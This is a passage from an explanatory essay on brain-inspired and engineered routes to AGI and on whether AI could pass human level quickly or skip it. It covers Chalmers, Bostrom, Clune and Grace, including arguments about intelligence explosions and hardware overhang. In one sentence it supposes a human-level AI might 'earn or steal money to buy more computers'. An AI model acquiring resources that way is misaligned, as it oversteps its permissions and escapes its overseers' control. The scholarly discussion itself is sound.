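# Engineered and brain-inspired routes to artificial general intelligence, and whether engineering could skip human-level AI

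## The routes to general AI and what skipping human level could mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is artificial intelligence that matches people on most or all cognitive tasks. Researchers have pursued it in two broad ways. Some take the brain as their model and try to reproduce it in a computer, borrow the principles on which it works, or repeat in software the evolution that produced it. Others treat intelligence as an engineering problem and use theory, experiment and simulation to design a machine's structure and training, without using the brain as a blueprint.

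The route to AGI may affect what follows it as well as when it arrives. A faithful copy of a human brain would start with roughly human abilities, but an engineered machine has no such obvious tie to the human level. Engineers might therefore produce superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, without first producing a machine about as able as a person. How plausible that is depends a good deal on what "without first" means.

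### Copying brains and engineering from scratch

Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, organised *The technological singularity* (2015), a short book for general readers, around the contrast between brain-inspired and engineered AI. One chapter is titled "Whole brain emulation", which means a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. The next is titled "Engineering AI". Penguin Random House's description of the book words the contrast as AI "both biologically inspired and engineered from scratch".

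According to the physicist Sidney Perkowitz (2016), in *Removing Humans from the AI Loop*, Shanahan's biological route would begin with the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain, then add billions more and new parts such as modules for language. Because people would design these additions, the machine would no longer be a copy of an existing brain, and even the biological route would end in a fair amount of engineering. The fullest public summary of the engineered route, a review on the blog Techietonics, describes two processes, neither of which involves neurons. Machine learning builds a probabilistic model of the world and uses it to make predictions. Optimisation then looks for the actions that should earn the most reward, a numerical score for how well things have gone. The system repeats both processes and improves as it goes.

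Shanahan's own statements put human-level AI first on either route. Perkowitz quotes him as saying that human-level AIs would "almost inevitably" lead to superintelligence, and the Penguin Random House description places the transition after human-level AI, perhaps very rapidly. Shanahan put it most plainly in *Satori Before Singularity* (2012), where he wrote that "if human-level AI doesn't come about, there will be no AI+", meaning a machine of significantly greater cognitive sophistication than a human being. But he introduces AI+ in that paper as the product of a human-level AI that either designs its successor or becomes AI+ itself, so his 2012 statement is true by definition. It gives no independent reason to think that every engineered machine must match people before surpassing them.

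### Longer lists of routes

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes four methods of creating general AI. Emulation simulates a brain neuron by neuron. Artificial evolution improves a population of AIs through variation and selection. In direct programming, people write the whole program, perhaps with a database of knowledge about the world. In machine learning, they write only a starting system and a learning algorithm, and the system develops intelligence in the right sort of environment. Chalmers doubts that direct programming will succeed but rules out none of the others. He also thinks it matters whether a method is extendible, meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems, and he is least sure that emulation is.

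In *AI-GAs*, the computer scientist Jeff Clune (2019) divides the field by how much of the work people do by hand. On what he calls the manual path, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, and then somebody assembles them. His list of blocks, which he acknowledges is partial, has dozens of entries, including attention mechanisms, external memory and planning algorithms. He worries more about assembly than discovery, because a block that works well with some components may fail with others, and a machine with hundreds of interacting parts is very hard to debug.

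Clune prefers to automate the work with an AI-generating algorithm, a program that itself learns how to produce general AI. It would have to find the network's architecture, its learning algorithm and the environments in which it learns, all of which people now mostly supply. Work on generating environments is the least developed. Clune and his colleagues made a start with POET, a program that invents obstacle courses for simulated robots. It copies a course that some robot can already handle, alters it slightly, discards the result if it is too hard or too easy for the current robots, and moves the best performer into each course it keeps. The courses become more varied and the robots more skilled without a person planning the sequence of courses.

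Clune's remaining path, the "mimic path", tries to recreate animal brains as faithfully as possible. He thought it was unlikely to be the fastest path because it doesn't use shortcuts. Even if a fairly simple artificial network could do everything a column of cortex does, researchers strictly following this path would still recreate the column in detail, which would take more computation.

| What people do | Shanahan | Chalmers | Clune |
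|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a whole brain in detail | Whole brain emulation | Emulation | Mimic path |
| Borrow some of the brain's design principles | Biologically inspired AI | No separate method | Manual path |
| Vary and select among a population of AIs | No separate chapter | Artificial evolution | One possible AI-generating algorithm |
| Write the program by hand | Engineered from scratch | Direct programming | Manual path |
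| Design a network and a learning algorithm, then train it | Engineered from scratch | Machine learning | Manual path, with more and more of it automated |
| Automate the design of the learner and of its training | No separate chapter | Machine learning or artificial evolution | AI-generating algorithm |

The lists differ most on AI that copies some of the brain's design principles but not a whole brain. This is often called neuromorphic AI, though engineers also use the word for chips that physically resemble nervous tissue. Such a system falls on the biological side of Shanahan's contrast, but Clune puts it on the manual path because people have abstracted a principle from neuroscience and built it in whatever form works. AI-generating algorithms are hard to classify for a different reason. People engineer the search that produces the AI, but Clune models the idea on what evolution did.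 He still insists that it is not an "evolutionary approach", because the search that improves the learner could use other mathematical methods. Clune expected real projects to mix the paths.

### Why deep learning is a mixed case

Nearly all of today's leading systems come from deep learning, which fits several rows of the table. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes a signal to the next layer. People choose how to arrange the units, what data to train on, and an objective, which is a number that measures how badly the network is doing (for a language model, typically its error in predicting the next piece of a text). An optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error. The procedure finds weights that translate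 French because doing so lowers the error, without anyone writing down how to translate.

People have also been designing less of each AI system. According to Clune, computer vision programmers first tried to write the whole system, then wrote detectors for edges and textures and let a learning algorithm combine them, and from about 2012 let networks learn everything from the images. Some of the best image classifiers of 2019 used architectures found by a search algorithm.

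Deep learning still counts as engineered AI, because people design the structure and the training without copying a brain. But the term "engineered" can mislead, because a bridge designer calculates the load before construction, while the developers of a large network learn much of what it can do by testing it after training. They cannot simply specify human-level ability in advance, which is one reason to take seriously the possibility of overshooting it.

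### Human level, superintelligence and Good's explosion

In the talk *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) gave a working definition of intelligence as the extent to which an agent can cope with problems and reach its goals across many different kinds of environment. He stressed variety, which even a very strong chess engine almost entirely lacks.

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. *AI* is at least as intelligent as an average human. *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++*, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Most definitions of superintelligence require much less. A machine that only thinks faster does not reach a higher level, since Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate quantities. Shanahan likewise does not count a system as AI+ if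 it could be achieved just by making human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous.

So human level is a range, which on any task runs from a beginner or weak performer to the best person alive. The gap between AI and AI+ is the upper part of this range. Other scales divide it more finely. The Australian ADM+S Centre's *What is AI superintelligence?* describes one by the researcher Meredith Ringel Morris, in which an "emerging" general AI matches or slightly outperforms an unskilled person and a "competent" one is as good as half of skilled adults.

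A machine might move beyond this range through a process that the statistician I. J. Good described in a 1965 article, which Chalmers takes as his starting point. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". The process of AI improving the methods used to make AI is now called recursive self-improvement.

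Chalmers separates this from a "speed explosion". Suppose processor speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are themselves programs running on the processors. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on, so the total never exceeds four years. Physical limits would stop the series at some point, but machine researchers could still make a great deal of progress in a short calendar time.

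Good's argument starts with a machine that already surpasses every human, so it concerns progress from AI+ to AI++. Whether AI skips human level depends on what happens earlier, as it enters the human range and then exceeds it.

### Three senses of skipping

Three quite different events could pass for skipping human level, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence at all for another.

In a *fast crossing*, human-level machines exist, but AI passes through the human range so quickly that people hardly use it there. For example, a program that plays a game like a beginner in March and beats the world champion in June has made a fast crossing in that game. In the *Spectator* conversation with Phillips, the writer on AI risk Eliezer Yudkowsky described something similar when he said that superintelligence is what you have when you get to human level "and then keep going". Chalmers argues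 that AI+ would follow AI "soon after", but he stipulates that this means within decades, and people who had worked beside human-level machines for twenty years would not say that AI had skipped human level. A crossing can sensibly be called fast if it takes less time than firms and public bodies need to put a new system to use.

Dated records of AI performance are direct evidence of how quickly AI might cross the range of human ability. They support a fast crossing if AI typically goes from matching weak human performers to beating the best within months, but not if it stays at the level of a middling professional for years while people come to rely on it. Quick crossings on single tasks are weaker evidence than they seem, because AI may reach the human range at different times on different tasks. If those dates are spread over half a century, the crossing for general ability also takes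 half a century, even if each task takes only a year.

With an *uneven profile*, the first AI to match people at everything already far exceeds them at most things. This does not depend on speed. For example, a system might outdo every living mathematician but learn an unfamiliar card game more slowly than a ten-year-old. By the time it caught up with the child, it would be far ahead of people at nearly everything else, so no machine of all-round human ability would ever have existed. Shanahan watched a small version of this in his laboratory with DQN, a program from the company DeepMind that learned Atari video games from scratch. It reached superhuman scores on many of them, yet while learning *Space Invaders* it spent hours being, in his words, "utterly useless".

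Chalmers's reason to expect such profiles is that abilities that go together in people need not go together in machines. Shanahan similarly suggests that AI may have strengths and weaknesses that complement ours, though he still calls such AI human-level. John Wyatt quotes the passage in Tech Human's *The Technological Singularity*, a review of Shanahan's book.

The main indicator is the spread between a system's best and worst abilities, measured against people. An uneven profile becomes more likely if the spread stays wide while the weakest abilities improve, and less likely if the strongest level off a little above the human range and the rest catch up. If AGI is defined as matching people at most tasks rather than all, a lopsided system qualifies earlier, when its lead in its strongest abilities is smaller, so it skips less of the human-level stage.

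Skipping human level most literally means a *leap*, in which one system is well below human level overall and its successor is well above it. For example, a developer's current model might be unable to do an ordinary office job, and its next model might beat the best specialists in every field. A leap need not be quick, since years could separate the two models. AI could also cross human level quickly without a leap, through many small improvements within a month.

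Clune comes closest to describing a leap. He thought an AI-generating algorithm might do little of interest until it had the last missing ingredient or enough computing power, and that a "large step-change" could then arrive before anyone believed success was in sight. He also thought this unlikely to happen soon, and expected signs of much progress beforehand. Chalmers argues that recursive self-improvement "need not start at the human level", because a system far less intelligent than people might still be able to design a better successor, though he adds that it is not obvious that any system below human level has this capacity. The series he describes still passes through AI and AI+ before reaching AI++, so human-level AI would be built, but by machines rather than people.

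A leap past human level would appear as a gap between consecutive systems wider than the whole human range. A long series of systems, each modestly better than the last, would be evidence against a leap. Public releases are poor evidence because a company can withhold its intermediate models, making steady progress look like a jump. Training is also gradual, and developers save copies of a network along the way. If a copy saved halfway through training performs at about human level, the network passed through that level quickly rather than skipping it.

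## Philosophical arguments for and against passing human level without stopping

Chalmers thinks the human brain is unlikely to be close to the limits of what physics allows, so AI probably has room to improve beyond human level. This doesn't settle whether AI would stay near human level for long before surpassing it. The philosophical arguments on this question support skipping in different senses, and only one directly supports a leap past human level.

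The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses several of them in *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He separates the difficulty of reaching human level from the difficulty of improving an AI that is already there, and warns against assuming that the second is greater. He writes the speed of progress as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

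Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. AI would pass quickly through the human range if effort rose sharply around human level, or if improvement suddenly became easier there. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's notes on the chapter, points out that the equation is true by definition. The equation therefore can't show that either change will happen.

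Bostrom expects effort to rise because a system near human level would attract money and researchers. The reading-group notes compare this with renewable energy, where research funding rose steeply around 1980 after an oil crisis, but measured progress hardly sped up. This is only one example, but it suggests that extra funding doesn't always bring faster progress. The other arguments mostly concern how hard improvement is, or what a new AI could do for itself.

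### Extendible methods and copied brains

Chalmers's argument for getting from AI to AI+ has three premises: people will build human-level AI by an extendible method, meaning one that is easy to improve; they will soon be able to improve it; and the improved method will produce AI+. The last two premises follow from the definition of an extendible method, so the argument depends on the first.

Chalmers argues that AI could be improved past human level by considering the ways it might be built. A hand-written AI would probably have room for improvement, as almost every program does. If people had used machine learning, they could improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer, and they could do much the same with artificial evolution. Chalmers notes that not every method can be extended like this. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better doesn't produce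 more intelligent children.

Whole brain emulation has a similar problem. Once a computer model reproduces a person's behaviour, making the model more accurate only makes it more like that person.

People could still improve an emulation in other ways. Chalmers mentions faster hardware, large clusters of emulations, and changes to the emulated brain. Bostrom thinks improvement might become much easier once the first emulation works, because it is mostly a software job, while building the first emulation could take hundreds of high-throughput scanning machines. Developers could add neurons to an area of cortex to see what happens, look for simpler neuron models that run faster, or scan somebody with different talents. Managers could copy a good worker and run the copies at different speeds. In an earlier essay, also called *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) adds that each copy would start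 with all the knowledge its predecessors had accumulated.

Much of this adds speed or extra workers rather than intelligence. A thousand fast copies of an able engineer could do an enormous amount of work and still find some problems as baffling as the engineer does. Changing the brain's design could raise intelligence, but that would be engineering rather than copying. Bostrom also says that fundamental changes to the architecture are no longer emulation. So copying a brain would very likely lead to a stage of roughly human-level AI, though it might be short.

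An opponent could argue that humans are already at a limit, or at a local peak with no easy path to anything more intelligent. Chalmers finds this implausible, and it would be quite a coincidence if the limit fell exactly at our level. A more modest objection is that people may be able to extend a method in some subjects but not in others. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, much recent progress has relied on training with answers that can be checked automatically. Performance may level off where no such check exists. If so, an AI could develop an uneven profile, improving quickly in mathematics but slowly at work that is hard to score.

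Even if we grant all its premises, Chalmers's argument gives little support to the idea that AI would cross the human range quickly, because by "soon" he means within decades. It gives no support to the idea that AI would skip that range, because people usually extend a method through many small improvements, and several of those could produce machines within it.

### Self-improvement from below human level

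If AI could improve itself without people's help, it might cross the range much faster. Chalmers allows that this process could begin well below human level. The system would have to be able to design a better designer, and the gains could not shrink too quickly from one generation to the next. In his example of gains that do, a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, so the total gain never exceeds about 21%. A system that started at half of human level would stop improving far short of it.

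Chalmers has doubts about systems below human level because he lacks a good example of one creating a greater intelligence. The clearest case of an intelligence that can do so is humanity, and even that case depends on the prediction that people will build AI+. His footnote offers two weaker candidates, the Gödel machine and evolution. The Gödel machine is computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites its own code when it can prove that the change is worthwhile. Nobody had built one, and Chalmers saw large practical obstacles. In evolution, less intelligent animals gave rise to more intelligent ones, but he sets this example aside because he has a more direct kind of creation in mind.

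There is more evidence now than in 2010. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists cases in which AI found better procedures for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped write code for new AI systems and ran experiments to improve them. The first two date from 2016 and 2022, when no AI was near human level overall. So a system can contribute to AI research long before it matches people in general ability. But people ran the rest of the process in those early cases, and Chalmers was asking about a system that could keep the series going.

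A system that does only a small part of the work of improving itself may speed up that work very little. *Superintelligence 6* illustrates this with Google. Suppose the company makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working time searching. They save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. The feedback becomes strong only when a system does most of the work of improving itself, a point that Bostrom calls the crossover.

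The research group AI Impacts makes a related objection in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review of arguments that AI will advance in sudden jumps. The group argues that positive feedback loops are common, but very few run fast enough and far enough to dominate the world around them. It accepts that a loop of AI improving AI might start early, since an AI could match people at AI development well before it reached human level in general.

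Whether self-improvement would skip human level also depends on the size of each step and how long it takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* stresses that the process moves in discrete steps. If *A*ₙ is the system's ability after *n* rounds and *f*(*A*ₙ) is the next gain, then

*A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ + *f*(*A*ₙ)

Suppose the best person is three times as able as a weak performer, and each generation of AI is 20% better than the last. AI would then take about six generations to cross the human range, since 1.2 to the sixth power is about 3. That would take six weeks if each generation took a week, or six years if each took a year. However long each generation takes, AI would skip the range only if its ability more than tripled in a single generation.

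The Forethought paper warns that self-improvement could enlarge the jump from one released model to the next, but it questions whether the time per generation can shrink towards zero. Adjusting the software around a model may take seconds, but designing a better way to train one takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. Self-improvement from a low starting point therefore supports a fast passage through human level better than a leap over it, and the argument needs evidence that the slower parts of the work can speed up too.

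### One missing insight

Bostrom's most direct argument for a leap doesn't depend on AI improving itself. Suppose programmers have almost everything general AI requires, but they lack one key insight for years. Without it, their best system remains below human level. When somebody has the insight, the AI might go from below to far above human level "without even touching the intermediary rungs".

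Passing human level without stopping is more plausible for engineered AI than for emulation. Researchers who copy brains would probably manage an insect first and perhaps a mouse later, and they could use each success to estimate how much work remained. Bostrom thinks that engineered AI may have no such milestones. Its developers could seem to have no hope of success until a breakthrough shows that they had been close to finishing.

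But for a missing insight to take AI past human level without stopping, the other components must already be good enough for superintelligence, even though nobody has seen them work together. The missing component must also be close to indispensable, or a poor substitute would have given earlier systems partial success. And it has to work well almost at once. Early versions of an invention are often crude, and if engineers spend years refining the new component, the whole system may improve gradually too.

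A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion accepted that a late insight could have this effect but objected that it rarely happens on a large scale. The participant added that the argument is not specific to intelligence, because one could make it about any unfinished project. AI Impacts has tried to find out how rare such jumps in progress are. It measures each jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. A jump in the ratings of chess programs in 2007, for example, equaled a little over five years of progress. Across all technologies, AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years, including nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and knew of several other likely cases.

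Those figures exclude jumps from zero machines to one, which happen whenever somebody builds the first machine of a new type. AI Impacts considers these jumps common but uninteresting. A defender of Bostrom could say that general AI will be the first of its type. AI Impacts answers that if the new machine mattered, some older and broader measure would also jump, such as how much profit a firm can make from given resources. Jumps in measures like that seem to be rare.

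Intelligence might still be special if it depends on one fairly simple algorithm, because its discoverers would then get nearly all the benefit in one step. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things without causing a large jump. It adds that deep learning may already be the algorithm, in which case the remaining task is mostly to gather enough hardware, which one would normally expect to be gradual. The low rate of past jumps makes a jump improbable here but does not rule it out. AI Impacts finds the case for one weak but calls the question open, and it had not finished its survey of past technologies.

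Bostrom also describes how steady progress could look like a leap. In his example, an AI has both specialised techniques and a general reasoner, and always uses whichever gives the better answer. The specialised techniques stay at 0.6 of human level, while the general reasoner starts at 0.1 and gains 0.1 a month. The whole system appears to make no progress for five months, then improves by 0.1 a month. Observers would be surprised when it started to improve, even though no month brought a large jump. Such hidden progress could make people underestimate how soon AI will reach human level, and if the general reasoner were improving very quickly, they might have little warning before it quickly passed that level.

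### How narrow the human range is

Yudkowsky's argument for a fast crossing starts from the similarity of human brains. Bostrom quotes a passage in which he describes AI creeping up the scale past mice and chimpanzees, then crossing the "tiny gap from infra-idiot to ultra-Einstein" in about a month. The reasoning has four steps:

1. The brains of the least and most intelligent people are almost identical compared with the brains of other animals.
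2. Only a small improvement in design therefore separates the least intelligent person from the most intelligent.
3. AI developers will make improvements of that size at least as quickly as they made earlier ones.
4. AI will therefore cross the human range quickly.

If the human range were narrower than the usual gap between one AI system and the next, the same reasoning would support a leap past it. Yudkowsky also argues that people tend to regard everything below human level as simply stupid, so they may overlook the progress AI makes before it enters the human range.

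Katja Grace of AI Impacts rejects the second step. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), she imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look almost the same, though some travel at hundreds of miles per hour and others can barely move. A slow one may only have a broken fuel tank. It already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one, so a mechanic could repair it in an afternoon. Someone building a car from scratch might look at the yard and expect that once their car reaches two miles per hour, it will soon be as fast as the best of them, when they might still face two centuries of work. Similarly, the most intelligent people may have better-functioning copies of a design that everyone shares.

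Grace backs this up with genetics. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them. If many of them reduce intelligence, the balance between mutation and selection will keep people's intelligence varied, however hard it is to design a better brain. The variation is then weak evidence of how hard the design work is, unless the harm from a typical mutation happens to match the size of a typical engineering improvement. This removes a reason for thinking that AI developers will find the human range narrow, though it doesn't show that the range is wide.

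Grace also pointed out that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, yet AI passed the level of dead people long ago without then quickly surpassing the living. One reader objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters most. Grace agreed, and said her point was that two brains can look alike and differ in something essential. The reader also suggested that computers might quickly become better copies of an existing design. Grace replied that state-of-the-art AI is by definition the best that anyone has designed. For the reader's suggestion to hold, developers would need to have an excellent design but only faulty versions of it, which would be strange after so much effort.

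The blogger Scott Alexander once found Yudkowsky's argument convincing. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on his site Slate Star Codex, he writes that it would allow AI to reach the level of a mouse in 2020, a chimpanzee in 2030, an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. He changed his mind after seeing Grace's records of AI progress, in which chess programs, for instance, took decades to go from beating beginners to beating the world champion. But he doesn't think mutations fully explain the conflict, because the difference between a mouse and an average person still seems to him far greater than the difference between that person and Einstein.

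One of Alexander's alternatives is that most people use very little of their brain's capacity on tasks such as chess. He compares them to a child whose parents have locked a powerful gaming computer so that it runs only the building game *Minecraft*. The child can build a calculator out of *Minecraft* blocks, but it will be hopelessly slow. A poor chess player may be doing something similar, while a master has learned to apply the visual system directly to the board. If so, AI's slow crossing of the human range in chess is weak evidence about abilities for which the brain evolved, and AI could still cross those quickly. But Alexander himself points out that driving uses vision and movement, and in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to have been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

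Another possibility is that AI was never really within the human range on these tasks. Its abilities may have been uneven even within a single task, with an average that happened to look human. Self-driving cars, for example, had faster reflexes than people but coped badly with ice or animals on the road. Alexander found it suspicious that such averages fell within the human range so often. One of his readers suggested this was because people only hold contests between humans and computers when both have a chance of winning.

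The human range may instead be very wide. Alexander imagines a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the least intelligent person 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI started at zero and gained four points a year, it would reach the chimpanzee's level after five years and then spend more than 37 years within the human range. That would make a fast crossing unlikely. But he adds that if evolution could raise intelligence so far above a chimpanzee's in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up. He compares it to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but can then be made bigger by adding more hydrogen.

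"Wide" is also hard to define without an agreed scale. Alexander looks at a measure of brain size relative to body size, on which mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger as a ratio (fivefold against threefold), but the gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger as a difference (5 points against 2). *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* finds the same ambiguity in chess, where progress has been roughly linear in standard Elo ratings but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Comparing brains therefore can't show how long AI would take to cross the range, and dated records of performance are better evidence. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that he underestimated the distance between his village idiot and Einstein.

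The records might still mislead about general AI, for a reason Grace (2015) suggests in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*. Doubling a chess program's hardware adds only 30 to 60 Elo points, but she estimates very roughly that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300. Brain size typically varies by about 10% from person to person, so a doubling is some seven times the usual variation. From the modest correlation between brain size and intelligence, she infers that a doubling would greatly increase intelligence, and therefore chess skill. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the brain sizes observed in people, and she calls the figures only suggestive. If they are roughly right, an AI based on how people think could cross the human range faster than chess programs did, and the brain-inspired route might be quicker through that range than the engineered one.

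### Text and hardware waiting for a capable AI

Bostrom describes another way AI might pass quickly through the human range. He imagines an AI that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of TextRunner, a program that extracted information from 500 million web pages. The AI thinks much faster than an adult and has a better memory, but it knows far less, and he supposes these differences roughly cancel out. Within a few weeks it has mastered everything in the Library of Congress. It now knows more than any person and still thinks much faster, so he calls it at least weakly superintelligent. An emulation would gain less from the same library because it would inherit some of the limits of human memory.

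The developers might also have a large supply of computing power that the new software could use immediately, which Bostrom calls a "hardware overhang". He estimates that if the first human-level program ran on a personal computer, a million dollars could buy it thousands of times as much computing power, though a program that already needed a supercomputer would be much more expensive to expand. Text and hardware together could take a program past human level quickly even if nobody found a better algorithm.

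A participant in *Superintelligence 6* questioned whether developers would leave internet text and cheap hardware unused until AI reached human level. An AI that reads at enormous speed would probably have read most of the internet while it was still learning to read well, and its developers would have added cheap hardware earlier if that improved performance. Companies have followed this pattern with text, training language models on a large part of the public web from the beginning, long before anyone would describe them as human-level.

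Another participant answered that the ability to use these resources might appear suddenly. A system below human level might be unable to learn from books until somebody finds the right algorithm. The participant admitted that this argument still needs a separate reason to expect a sudden improvement in reading, so it again depends on a late insight. A human-level AI might also earn or steal money to buy more computers. That could matter a great deal to a small team, but much less to a project with a government's budget.

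Training an AI usually takes far more computation than running it, so a developer that has just finished training one can run a very large number of copies. AI Impacts accepts this but points out that it is true of most software. When a company releases a new audio player, millions of people can install it at once, but it replaces players that were only slightly worse. Many copies of a new AI would likewise replace many copies of its predecessor, so copying could make a leap more consequential without causing it.

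Unused text and hardware therefore matter most if human-level AI comes as a surprise, from a small project or a neglected method. Even then, an AI can gain from existing text only once. That gain might carry it through much of the human range, but further progress would have to come from something else.

### When one ability lags behind

The arguments so far mostly treat human level as a single point on a scale, which makes it harder to understand how an AI could be better than people at some skills and worse at others. In *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, Grace (2015) gives arithmetic as an example of a skill at which any human-level AI would already be far better than people.

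Whether an AI has reached human level overall depends on how we combine measures of its different abilities. For example, an AI might be at 20 times human level in mathematics, 8 times in programming, 5 times in translation, 3 times in medical diagnosis, and 0.2 times in learning an unfamiliar job. If a system is only as good as its weakest ability, this one is at 0.2, well below human level. Another method is to take the geometric mean, which here is the fifth root of the product of the five numbers. The product is 480, so the mean is about 3.4, and by that measure the system is already far above human level.

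Now suppose the first four abilities stay where they are and only the last improves.

| Last ability | Overall level, by weakest ability | Overall level, by geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.9 |

If the developers raise the last ability gradually from 0.2 to 1, the first system to match people at everything will have an uneven profile, because it will be three to twenty times better than people at four of the five abilities. There is no leap, since each system is only modestly better than the one before. The improvement from 0.2 to 1 could even take ten years, during which people might use the system every day for its strengths.

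A leap would require the last ability to jump, for example from 0.2 in one system to 3 in the next. Measured by the weakest ability, the overall level would rise fifteenfold and skip human level. Measured by the geometric mean, it would rise from 3.4 to 5.9, and the first system would already be above human level. The same change can therefore be a leap on one measure and an ordinary improvement on another. One version of Chalmers's argument does not need a single measure of intelligence, but anyone who predicts a leap past human level has to say which abilities count and how to combine them.

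For many jobs, the weakest ability is probably the right one to look at, since a worker who can't do one part of a job can't do the whole job alone, however good they are at the rest. AI Impacts gives the example of a self-driving car, which may be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time it is safe enough to drive in all conditions. Cyclists' safety could therefore improve abruptly when such cars become common.

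The group doubts that this often produces large jumps. A new kind of system is likely to be much better in some respects than the one it replaces, yet large jumps are rare. People can also use a machine's strengths before it is ready to replace them, as drivers do when they follow a computer's directions. Other strengths are harder to share. If a computer reacts faster than any driver but can't yet steer safely, nobody can combine its reaction speed with a human's steering, so that advantage goes unused until the computer can drive by itself.

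## What evolution shows about building intelligence by blind search

Any argument about AI passing human level assumes that people can build AI that reaches it. Evolution gives a reason to think they can. Chalmers argues that since evolution produced human-level intelligence without any intelligence or foresight, people should be able to do it much faster by using their own intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

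Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of the argument. The first is that building intelligence can't be extremely hard, because blind selection did it, so engineers will probably find some way to do it too. Accepting this version requires a separate reason to trust engineers, and someone who trusts them enough doesn't need evolution as evidence. The second is that engineers could run artificial evolution on fast computers until it gives similar results, which depends on how much computing that would take.

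Both versions also assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce us. Chalmers mentions luck as one way to resist his argument, but Shulman and Bostrom show that luck is harder to rule out than it looks.

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Evolution might reach human-level intelligence through a series of small improvements on most planets with life, or it might succeed on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, everyone who wonders how likely it is lives on a planet where it succeeded. Because of this observation selection effect, we could not have observed a failure here, so evolution's success on Earth may be very weak evidence about how likely it is to succeed elsewhere.

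How little depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain it with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, ten people come into existence, and if it lands tails, a thousand do. Each person has a numbered room, and you find yourself in one of the first ten. There are two leading ways to work out how the coin probably landed:

- The *self-sampling assumption* tells you to reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, here everyone in the rooms. Before you see your number, heads and tails are equally likely. After heads everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1% of people are, so your number makes heads 100 times as likely as tails.
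- The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence favours possibilities with more observers. You therefore start out favouring tails by 100 to 1. Your room number favours heads by the same factor, so you end up at even odds.

If we apply only the self-sampling assumption and count ourselves among all evolved intelligent beings, our existence is no evidence that intelligence evolves easily. The self-indication assumption multiplies the odds of easy evolution over hard evolution by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would swamp nearly any biological evidence to the contrary. But many people find its consequences hard to accept. For example, anyone who gives the slightest chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. People who reject such reasoning have to look at the biological record.

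### Clever animals and the time evolution took

The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved once, among our own ancestors, and doesn't require it to have evolved in octopuses too. The last ancestor we share with them lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows separated from our line about 300 million years ago and elephants about 100 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

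So evolution can get from a very simple nervous system to learning, memory and tool use without a unique stroke of luck. Shulman and Bostrom accept this evidence with some reservations. An octopus brain may work in a way that could never scale up to human intelligence, just as a chess program can't be scaled up into a general reasoner. All these animals also inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and if neurons evolved only once, they may have been very hard to evolve. Finally, no other living species has reached human-level intelligence. This last reservation is weaker than it seems, because the first species to get there would probably fill the ecological role that a later one would have taken, as humans did.

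The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took about as long to evolve on Earth as the planet will remain habitable in total. We have no particular reason to expect those two periods to match. If intelligence typically evolved much faster, we would probably have appeared earlier. Carter therefore concluded that it typically takes far longer to evolve than planets stay habitable, and that most Earth-like planets never produce it.

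But the same approach limits how many very unlikely steps there were. Call a step hard if it would take longer, on average, than the whole period in which the planet can support life. The chance of completing *n* such steps in a row within time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. Among planets where intelligence appears in time, the share where it appears at least as early as it did on Earth is therefore

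(time taken ÷ habitable period)ⁿ

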